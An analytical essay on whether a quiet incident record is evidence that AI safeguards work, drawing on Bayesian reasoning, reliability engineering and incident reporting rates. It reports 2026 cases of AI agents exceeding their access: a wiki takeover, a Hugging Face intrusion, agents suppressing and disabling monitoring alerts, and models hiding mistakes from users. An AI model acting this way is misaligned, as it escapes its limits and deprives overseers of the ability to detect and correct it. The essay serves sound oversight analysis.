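# Whether the absence of reported incidents is evidence that AI safety measures work

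## What is claimed when a quiet record is credited to safety measures?

Companies and governments often treat an absence of serious harm as evidence that their safety measures work. Security officials have long made this argument about terrorism, and AI developers now make it too. On 11 April 2025 Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Sam Altman on stage why people had left OpenAI's safety team. Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said little about the departures. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety*, he pointed instead to "our track record", added that something like 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems, and said the company was "very proud of the safety track record".

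Altman claimed that a great many people could have come to harm and that few did in any way that would count against the record. He left unsaid that the company's safety work produced this result, though without that claim his remark doesn't answer a question about a safety team. Anderson objected that track record "isn't the issue in a way", because the power of the systems was growing exponentially. Altman agreed that the stakes were rising, and defended OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and learning from their use "while the stakes are relatively low". That defence somewhat weakens his first answer, because if the stakes were low, one would expect a good record even from mediocre safeguards.

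### The terms of the claim

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describe the main safeguards for these models: tests for dangerous capabilities, training that makes a model behave as its developer intends (alignment), sealed computing environments (sandboxes), and monitoring of what models and users do.

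An incident is an event in which an AI system, or another hazard under discussion, causes harm or breaches a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A safeguard, or safety measure, is anything meant to prevent an incident or limit its harm.

An incident becomes public only when it is reported, which may happen late or never. In early September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hijacked a dormant German wiki site that spring. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) recounts that OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking and had chosen not to disclose it. Anyone who checked the public record in June would have found nothing about it. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident, once it has occurred, becomes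 publicly known within the period considered.

OpenAI said the wiki activity did not amount to a security incident, so the dispute was partly about what that term means. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential danger. Its list of harms, reproduced by beSpacific, includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A breach of a developer's limits that causes no harm could fall outside that definition, though it is an incident in the wider sense above. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether a year was free of incidents.

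Exposure is the amount of use, time or attempts over which incidents could have occurred. Altman's 10% of the world is a figure for exposure, but only exposure to the harm in question counts. Hundreds of millions of people who ask for recipes and homework help add almost nothing to the number of attempts to build a weapon. The threat rate is the number of incidents a year that would occur without the safeguard. It is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it directly while the safeguard is in place. Anyone who credits a safeguard with a quiet year is claiming that the year would have been worse without it.

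AI as a whole does not have a quiet record. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls during training and caused what it described as an unprecedented cyber incident involving Hugging Face, a software platform. On 16 September it published six reports of other misbehaviour, including cases of models hiding mistakes from users, and cautioned that these were not a full account. A claim of a quiet record therefore needs to specify a kind of harm and a period, which "AI has been safe so far" does not do. A claim that does, whether or not it is true, is "From January 2025 to June 2026 nobody reported a death from a biological weapon that a frontier model had helped to make."

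### Four explanations of the same quiet

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are one example of a quiet record. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, and intelligence agencies had warned of covert foreign campaigns. Yet the vote passed without major disruption, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), and there was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count.

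A quiet record may mean that the safeguards worked. *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* (Myers, 2026) describes the election centre that OpenAI opened in San Francisco on 29 October, where more than a dozen people watched around the clock for attempts to misuse ChatGPT. Anthropic had its own "war room". These teams may well have stopped some misuse, but OpenAI's centre opened only five days before the vote, so it cannot explain why September was quiet.

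A quiet record may also mean that the threat was weak. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but their efforts appeared minimal overall. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles. Many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe.

Harm may also have gone unseen or unreported. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some attempts might have gone unnoticed and would surface only much later, and that their targets had a reason to keep quiet.

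The remaining explanation is luck, which is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace. The Democrats won by a landslide, so a forged video that moved one voter in a hundred would not have changed the result. The same video could decide a close race, and safeguards don't determine how close a race is.

All four explanations can be true of the same election. One company may have blocked one operation while several others failed because they found no audience and another remains undiscovered. Evidence for one explanation therefore doesn't rule out the others, and a company that can prove it stopped an attack has not yet shown that its safeguards explain the lack of reported incidents.

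Anthropic has described both a safeguard that worked and earlier models that were too weak to give experts much help with dangerous biology. On 10 September 2026 the company published a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case it blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Anthropic also said that its 2025 models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It had therefore given them less stringent safeguards, aimed mostly at novices. It could no longer offer the same assurance for its current models, and had tightened the restrictions. If that is right,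 the weakness of the models explains the absence of expert misuse in 2025 better than the safeguards do, but it could not explain a similar absence in 2027.

Anthropic also said that it had disrupted every operation in the report. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted an X user who complained that the company's statements "cannot be verified". Even if its statements were verified, a company could list only the operations it had found.

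OpenAI describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails the others prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. A layer can therefore fail without any outward sign, and nobody outside the company can tell from a quiet record alone which layer prevented harm.

### How far a quiet year should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over a rival: it is how many times more probable the observation is if the one is true than if the other is. Suppose a year without a reported incident has probability 0.95 when the safeguards work and 0.80 when they do not. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who began with a belief of 50% that the safeguards work should then hold

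0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54,

or 54%. The quiet year is evidence, but there is very little of it, because the year would probably have been quiet anyway.

Such numbers could arise if no year holds more than one incident, the chance of one is 40% without a working safeguard and 10% with one, and the public hears of half of all incidents. With a failed safeguard, 60% of years pass without an incident by luck, and in another 20% an incident occurs but nobody reports it, which gives the 0.80. Changing the assumptions changes how much evidence a quiet year provides, as these invented cases show.

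| Assumption | Quiet year if safeguards work | Quiet year if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one quiet year, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54.3% |
| The public hears of every incident | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 60.0% |
| The public hears of one incident in ten | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 50.8% |
| The threat is a tenth as large, half of incidents reported | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 50.4% |

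The absence of reported incidents is more informative when reporting is better, but it is nearly worthless as a test of the safeguard if the threat was weak. A quiet year can even count slightly against the company's claim that the threat was serious and the safeguard worked. Under the table's assumptions, the probability of a quiet year is 0.95 if that claim is true and 0.98 if the threat was weak and the safeguard useless.

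### When absence of evidence counts

If an incident report is more probable when safeguards fail than when they work, then the absence of a report is some evidence against failure. The probabilities of a report and of no report add up to one under each hypothesis, so if failure makes a report more probable, it must make the absence of one less probable. The familiar slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false when taken literally.

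The slogan does have a point about how weak the evidence from silence can be. In the first example, a reported incident is four times as likely if the safeguards do not work (0.20) as if they do (0.05). A year with a reported incident would lower the probability that the safeguards work from 50% to 20%, while a year without one raised it only to 54%. Silence is strong evidence only when an incident would probably have been reported. If an AI system had shut down the power supply of a large city last night, it would be widely reported by morning, so the absence of such news is close to proof that it did not happen. But there might be no news for years if someone secretly copied a model's files, or learned a technique from a chatbot and had not yet used it.

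### The opposite error

People can also read quiet as a sign of danger. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California and later Chief Justice of the United States, did so on 21 February 1942, at a congressional hearing in San Francisco on whether to remove Japanese Americans from the coast. He noted that many people took the lack of sabotage since Pearl Harbor to mean that nobody had planned any. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, he called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He argued that the saboteurs were waiting for a set date and that the state was approaching an "invisible deadline". The chairman suggested that they would be fools to reveal their plans now. "Exactly", Warren replied, and explained that sporadic sabotage would have alerted the authorities.

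The reasoning has some merit, because a disciplined, timed plot would produce quiet. But quiet is at least as likely if there is no plot, so it cannot favour a plot over no plot. Suppose an official in December 1941 had put the chance of no threat at 50%, of scattered sabotage at 25% and of a timed plot at 25%. Suppose also that two quiet months were certain if there was no threat or a timed plot, but had a 20% chance if the threat was scattered sabotage. After two quiet months, the chance of a timed plot rises from 25% to about 31%, which may be why Warren felt that events were proving him right. However, the chance of scattered sabotage falls to about 6%, and the chance of any threat falls from 50% to 37.5%.

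Sabotage would have raised that last figure, in this example to 100%, so quiet had to lower it. A belief held today must equal the average of the beliefs one might hold tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each outcome (here 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 50%), so an outcome that would raise it must be balanced by one that would lower it. Someone who expects to grow more worried whatever happens should already be more worried before seeing the evidence.

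According to the official inquiry that the National Park Service publishes, members of Congress repeated the argument that the saboteurs were only waiting. The inquiry also records that the government conceded at every point that it had no evidence of actual sabotage or espionage by people of Japanese descent on the West Coast in February 1942. Warren later wrote, as VQR quotes him, that it had been wrong to act "without positive evidence of disloyalty".

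A critic who would take an AI disaster as proof of danger must also treat a calm year as slight evidence against danger, even if he suspects concealment. Companies have more latitude because they have three outcomes to consider: blocked attacks, successful attacks and nothing at all. A company can consistently treat both blocked attacks and an uneventful year as mild evidence that its safeguards work, but only if it accepts beforehand that a successful attack would be strong evidence against them.

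## How much can a clean record prove?

A clean record is a specified period in which nobody reported a specified kind of incident. Its strength as evidence that safety measures work depends mostly on how many incidents would have occurred without them. Doctors and aircraft engineers have interpreted such records for decades, and the mathematics they use is simple.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times and no patient has died. Let p be the chance of death in each operation, and assume the operations are independent. The chance of 100 survivals in a row is then (1 − p)^100. If p were 10%, that chance would be about 0.003%, so a death rate of 10% is hardly credible. If p were 1%, the chance would be about 37%, so the surgeon's record is quite compatible with a death rate of 1%.

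By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of p for which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%. For n operations, that value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

The surgeon can therefore put an upper bound of about 3% on the death rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. With only ten patients, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

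The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. This differs from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without a starting belief about the operation.

The rule also doesn't show why the rate was low. It puts an upper limit on how dangerous the operation was when this surgeon performed it, and that limit is the same whether the surgeon was unusually careful or the operation was harmless to begin with.

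### From a low rate to a working safeguard

Crediting a safeguard requires comparing the record with what would have happened without it. Let L be the threat rate (incidents a year without the safeguard), T the number of years, and f the share of incidents that the safeguard blocks if it works. Assume that incidents arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If the average number of incidents expected over the period is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m). This follows from dividing the period into n short slices, each with a chance m/n of an incident. The chance that no slice contains an incident is (1 − m/n)^n, which approaches e^(−m) as the slices get shorter.

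A useless safeguard leaves LT incidents to expect, and a working one leaves (1 − f)LT. The likelihood ratio of a clean record, for a working safeguard against a useless one, is therefore

exp(−(1 − f)LT) / exp(−LT) = exp(f × L × T).

The table applies this to a safeguard that would block 90% of incidents.

| Threat rate | Quiet period | Incidents expected without the safeguard | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it works, from 50% |
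|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50 years | 3 years | 0.06 | 1.06 | 51% |
| One a year | 3 years | 3 | about 15 | 94% |
| Ten a year | 1 year | 10 | about 8,100 | 99.99% |

A clean record is strong evidence that a safeguard works against frequent harms, but almost no evidence that it works against rare ones. In the top row, even a perfect safeguard (f = 1) gives a ratio of only 1.06. Raising a belief from 50% to 95% takes a ratio of 19. For a safeguard that blocks 90% of incidents, that requires a clean record over a period in which about 3.3 incidents would have occurred without it. That period is about four months if incidents would otherwise occur ten times a year, and about 164 years if they would occur once every 50 years.

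Each incident multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1 − f, here 0.1. If the threat rate is one every 50 years, it would take about 128 more years without an incident to offset that reduction.

A clean record also does little to distinguish a good safeguard from a better one. Suppose a safeguard blocks either 90% or 99% of incidents, and one incident is threatened each year. Three years without an incident are only 1.3 times as likely if it blocks 99% as if it blocks 90%. For catastrophic harms, this is the comparison a regulator would most like to make, because the weaker safeguard would allow ten times as many disasters.

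These calculations treat the threat rate as known and assume that every incident becomes public. If only half become public, the exponent halves. The figures in the table are therefore close to the best case for the argument from silence.

Success against common harms does not show that safeguards against rare ones work. A company whose filters face thousands of attempted scams a week can learn within days whether the filters work. If it also has safeguards against AI-assisted biological attack, a threat that might arise once in decades, it can learn almost nothing about them from the same weeks without incidents.

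According to Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, an average driver covering the same miles as its cars in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo's cars had none. But an average driver would also have had a 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of having none, and a clean record is only about three times as likely if Waymo's cars reduce such crashes by 90% as it is if they don't reduce them at all. Waymo has left Atlanta out of some comparisons because the mileage there was too small for a statistically significant result.

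Across all its cities, the company reports 55 fewer such crashes than average drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. Those figures imply about three crashes where about 58 were expected. They come from the company and depend on its estimate of how people would have driven. If they are roughly right, the record with three serious crashes is much better evidence of safety than the clean record in Atlanta.

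### What reliability engineers concluded

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for human driving in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to travel 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

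That is the best case, since a perfect run is unlikely. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, a few million clean miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock also noticed that the task gets harder as the cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer of the events needed to measure their safety.

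In a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor asked why anyone should assume a fleet of only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is sound, and it shows why miles driven matter more than years elapsed. City totals published by Waymo add up to about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to the distance that looked out of reach when Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million. But 100,000 cars would have to be on public roads before anyone had shown that they were safe enough to be there. OpenAI's policy of releasing AI systems and learning from their use has the same problem. Altman defended it by arguing that the stakes were still low.

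Aviation sets stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10^10 hours before failing. Testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years.

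Another approach is to find and fix faults, then extrapolate from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this on data from six experimental programs. They calculated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed before each program met the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Frequent faults appear early in testing, so the ones that remain are rare and hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, described tests of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of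 running.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. That record doesn't justify expecting a thousand years without failure. A regulator who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure needs a system that has already been observed to run for a billion hours without failing.

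Engineers often try to get around these limits with redundancy. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli showed how a clean record can mislead people who reason this way. Suppose that separate teams write several versions of a program, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Suppose also that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions fail independently, and overrate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

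In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI developer's layers of protection may also fail together, since a single clever prompt might defeat both a model's training and the filter behind it. A year without reported incidents therefore doesn't justify multiplying the layers' failure rates together.

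Not everyone accepts that such figures are unobtainable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about whether the tests could be trusted then became more important. Littlewood and Strigini still held that some systems need to be more reliable than anyone can credibly claim before the systems have been used.

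### When past operation counts at all

IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronic and software systems that keep industrial equipment safe, lets suppliers offer past operation as evidence that a system is "proven in use". Its guidance relies on the same mathematics, but the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3 when the confidence required is 99%. A supplier with 460,000 hours of failure-free operation can claim, with that confidence, a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours. At the standard's most demanding level, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so the same confidence would require 460 million hours, or more than 50,000 years for a single installation. All of these calculations assume that the hours were recorded under conditions like those the system will face in future use.

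Those hours count only if the item is the same, the use is the same, and the records are complete enough to include any failure.

A change to a system may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, although most statistical models of debugging assume that every repair works or that occasional setbacks average out over time. The only way Littlewood and Strigini could see to gain confidence that a repair had introduced no new fault was to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble. If a correction of a few lines needs such a run, a new AI model needs one even more, because it differs from the last model throughout.

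A product's reliability depends on how and where it is used. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and that engineers had no way to use a record from one setting to predict reliability in the next. A chatbot that has answered questions for a year without serious harm has no record as an agent that runs commands on a company's computers.

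Incomplete records spoil the calculation because every unlogged failure enters it as clean running time.

Frontier AI developers release new models every few months and keep finding new uses for them, so T in the formula rarely exceeds a year before the count has to restart. Anthropic, for example, says its 2025 models were weaker and had lighter safeguards than its current ones, so going through 2025 without reported incidents did not test the models or safeguards it has now.

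Something does carry over from earlier models. A developer might keep the same monitoring system through several generations, and its staff learn from each release. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of argument too. They imagined a development method that had succeeded in all n of its previous applications, and an observer who started with no opinion about it. The observer should expect the next application to succeed with probability

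(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten safe models, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh falls short of the required standard. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the ten earlier models actually met the standard and that the eleventh resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

### How long must a peace last?

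Historians face the same problem over centuries. Many scholars believe that large wars became rarer after 1945 and have proposed mechanisms to explain why. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether the record requires any explanation.

Clauset used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter. From 1823 to 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003 only five began, one every 12.8 years on average. Clauset then simulated histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed. He kept the wars' actual start dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. In 62% of these histories there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

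The percentage is high partly because it counts a calm stretch anywhere in the 181 years. If someone had named 1940 in advance as the start of a new era, ten large wars would have been expected by 2003 at the earlier rate, and the chance of five or fewer would have been only about 6%. Clauset's method is still fairer when people notice the peace only afterward, and the same is true when an AI company picks out its quiet months after they are over.

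Clauset also calculated how long the post-war pattern would have to continue before it could be distinguished from chance at the usual 95% level. It would take about 100 years from the end of his data, and only a few decades less even if no large war began after 2003. He allowed that some real change could be hidden in the record, though not a dramatic one.

A calm period between wars is especially hard to interpret because the sizes of wars follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most are small but a very few are so large that one can outweigh decades of quiet. In Clauset's model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any hundred years, yet the world would still look peaceful most of the time. AI harms may have a similar distribution, with many small incidents and a remote chance of a very large one. If so, we could learn little about the worst outcome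 from years of minor trouble.

Long periods without a disaster have made people overconfident before. The review *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that the decline of war must be evident even to a hasty reader of European history. Europe had recently had nearly forty years of peace, but the two world wars followed in the next century.

### What prior knowledge can add

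Clauset's method uses only the dates and sizes of wars. In Nautilus' interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model that also considered where wars happened, who fought them and why might shorten the wait. This suggests the best reply to the arguments above, which is that people who understand how a thing works can learn more from a short record than people who only count incidents, and nobody approaches a bridge, a vaccine or an AI model in complete ignorance.

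Statisticians can count prior knowledge as extra clean trials. In a version of the rule of three that Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, attributes to Jovanovic and Levy, the bound becomes 3/(n + b), where n is the number of clean trials observed and b is the number added for prior knowledge. A surgeon whose new operation differs only slightly from one with a long good record might reasonably claim a large b.

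The article Browne was commenting on, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, goes further, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". An analyst who pretends to know less than they do, to be safe, may produce figures that cause problems in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives one reason for this. Combining several pessimistic bounds compounds the pessimism, and a comparison between two treatments can come out wrong.

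The obvious worry with safety claims is that a supplier will claim whatever b it needs. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use expert knowledge without trusting it more than necessary. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who makes a claim about a system and admits some doubt. The analyst accepts the expert's stated confidence and makes the worst possible assumption about everything else.

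An invented case shows how this works. Experts are 90% sure that a safeguard's design makes a certain failure impossible, and they have no idea how often it would fail if they are wrong. The safeguard then meets 1,000 demands without failing. The analyst has to place the 10% of doubt on some failure rate. A rate of one in ten would almost certainly have shown itself by now, and a rate of one in a million would hardly matter. The worst assumption is a rate of about one in a thousand, which is high enough to be dangerous and low enough to have escaped notice so far. The chance of surviving 1,000 demands at that rate is 0.37, so the probability of failure on the next demand is at most about

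0.1 × 0.37 × 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.00004,

or 0.004%. An observer with no prior knowledge, who uses the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, would have to put it at about 0.1%. The experts' knowledge has made the same record worth 25 times as much. If they were only 50% sure, the worst case would be roughly 0.03%, and most of the gain would be gone.

The reply therefore succeeds where such confidence has a sound basis. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* adds that even very cautious results are useful, because a regulator can compare them with bolder claims based on looser reasoning. But the 90% has to come from a source other than the clean record. Engineers can often get it from physics. If they build a bridge for much heavier loads than it will carry, they have good reason to expect it to stand under ordinary traffic, because stress rises smoothly with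 load. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that software usually lacks this smoothness, since an unusual combination of inputs can cause a failure that no amount of ordinary use would have suggested. They also complained that the history of software engineering was full of strong claims for particular methods, backed by little evidence.

AI safeguards differ a good deal in how well their behaviour can be predicted from their design. If a developer runs a model on a machine with no network connection, there is a physical reason to expect that it won't send messages to the outside world, and a few months without incidents can usefully strengthen that expectation. If the safeguard is the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, nobody can yet work out from the design how the model will respond to a new kind of request. Confidence then has to rest on tests, which have their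 own limits, or on the developer's judgement.

A short clean record cannot make up for a lack of prior confidence that a system is safe. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand hours. The observer can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it before the test begins. A developer that cites a few quiet months as proof that a rare catastrophe won't happen is in the same position. A regulator would learn more by asking why the developer was confident at the start.

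## Would the public have heard if something had gone wrong?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a statistics portal belonging to the Australian government. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. The company apparently did not know for 54 days, then took another 44 to tell the public. At the end of June, even a complete search of public information would not have revealed the incident.

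The formula for the strength of a clean record as evidence assumed that the public hears of every incident, but in 2026 the public often heard of incidents months after they happened.

### From the event to the public

An outsider can usually count an incident only after somebody has noticed it, traced it to an AI system, reported it to an authority and made it public.

Noticing an incident can be the hardest part of reporting it. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, the dormant German site mentioned earlier, when they took it over, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so few people were likely to be watching it. Agents can also interfere with monitoring. OpenAI published a finding in early October that agents working inside the company had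 been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Sometimes outsiders notice what a developer has missed. In August, OpenAI disclosed two further incidents that its external testing partners had identified.

A victim who notices an intrusion may still not know who or what was behind it. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced just five days later that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI could examine what its agents had been doing, but nobody could do that for a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer.

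Telling an authority was mostly optional. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, Fortune (2026) noted in September.

Publication was also optional. In a statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki episode because it considered it similar to cases of misalignment (unintended behaviour) it had already described, and because the field had no clear standard for reporting them. Even if this explanation is sincere, a company that follows this rule will publish the first case of each kind and few of the later ones, so outsiders will learn what can go wrong but not how often.

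An incident can also become public without the company disclosing it. Outside researchers reconstructed the wiki incident from the site's edit history. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties reported them.

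### What missing reports do to the evidence

Suppose an incident must pass all four steps and has a two in three chance of passing each, independently of the others. Its chance of reaching the public is then (2/3)^4, or about 0.2, so most incidents would stay hidden even though each step works more often than not.

Let r be the reporting probability, with the threat rate L, the number of years T and the blocked share f as before. On average the public hears of r × LT incidents if the safeguard is useless and r × (1 − f)LT if it works, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record becomes

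exp(−r(1 − f)LT) / exp(−rLT) = exp(r × f × L × T).

The table shows what happens when a working safeguard would block 90% of incidents and three incidents would have occurred without it.

| Reporting probability | Likelihood ratio of a clean record | Belief that the safeguard works, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15 | 94% |
| 1/2 | 3.9 | 79% |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 1/5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1/10 | 1.3 | 57% |

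An observer who hears of one incident in five needs a clean record five times as long to learn as much as one who hears of them all, because r, the share of incidents that are reported, multiplies T, the length of the record, in the exponent. For the first observer, a clean three-year record provides as much evidence as about seven months would if every incident were reported.

That calculation assumes that the observer knows r. If a company can change r, silence is harder still to interpret. A safeguard that prevents nine incidents out of ten has the same effect on what the public hears as a confidentiality rule that prevents none but stops nine reports out of ten. If three incidents would otherwise occur and become public, the public expects to hear of 0.3 under either measure and has a 74% chance of hearing of none. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore exactly 1, however long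 the silence lasts.

The absence of reports is even weaker evidence that a safeguard works if incidents are less likely to be reported when it fails, as would happen if agents that escaped their limits also disabled the monitoring. Suppose that we expect 0.3 incidents over some period if the safeguard works and 3 if it fails, and that the public hears of every incident in the first case but only one in twenty in the second. The expected number of reports is then 0.3 if the safeguard works and 0.15 if it fails, so a period without reports would be slightly more probable if the safeguard had failed.

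A lawsuit gives a rough estimate of r for one company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) puts the public count at 28. With either figure, r is about a third, which would cut the likelihood ratio in the example from 15 to 2.5.

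No court has tested these allegations, and the ratio could mislead in either direction. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases come from the company's own account and are not 80 confirmed attacks. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI might well be more likely to publish a serious case than a trivial one. But OpenAI could count only the cases it had noticed. The ratio also describes November, after months of public pressure, and r was surely lower in June.

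OpenAI denies being secretive. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He has a point about the other laboratories, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. A company that searches its logs and answers an investigator's questions will also look worse than one that does neither.

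### The incidents of 2026

The table lists cases that became public in 2026 in which AI agents reached systems or websites outside the limits set for them. Most of the dates come from Bouke, who gives only the month for many events.

| What happened | When | Public from | Who noticed or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model put a file online so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
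| Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real target during an evaluation | April 2026 | July 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents shared files through a public website | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini made three intrusions during an evaluation | May 2026 | August 2026 | — |
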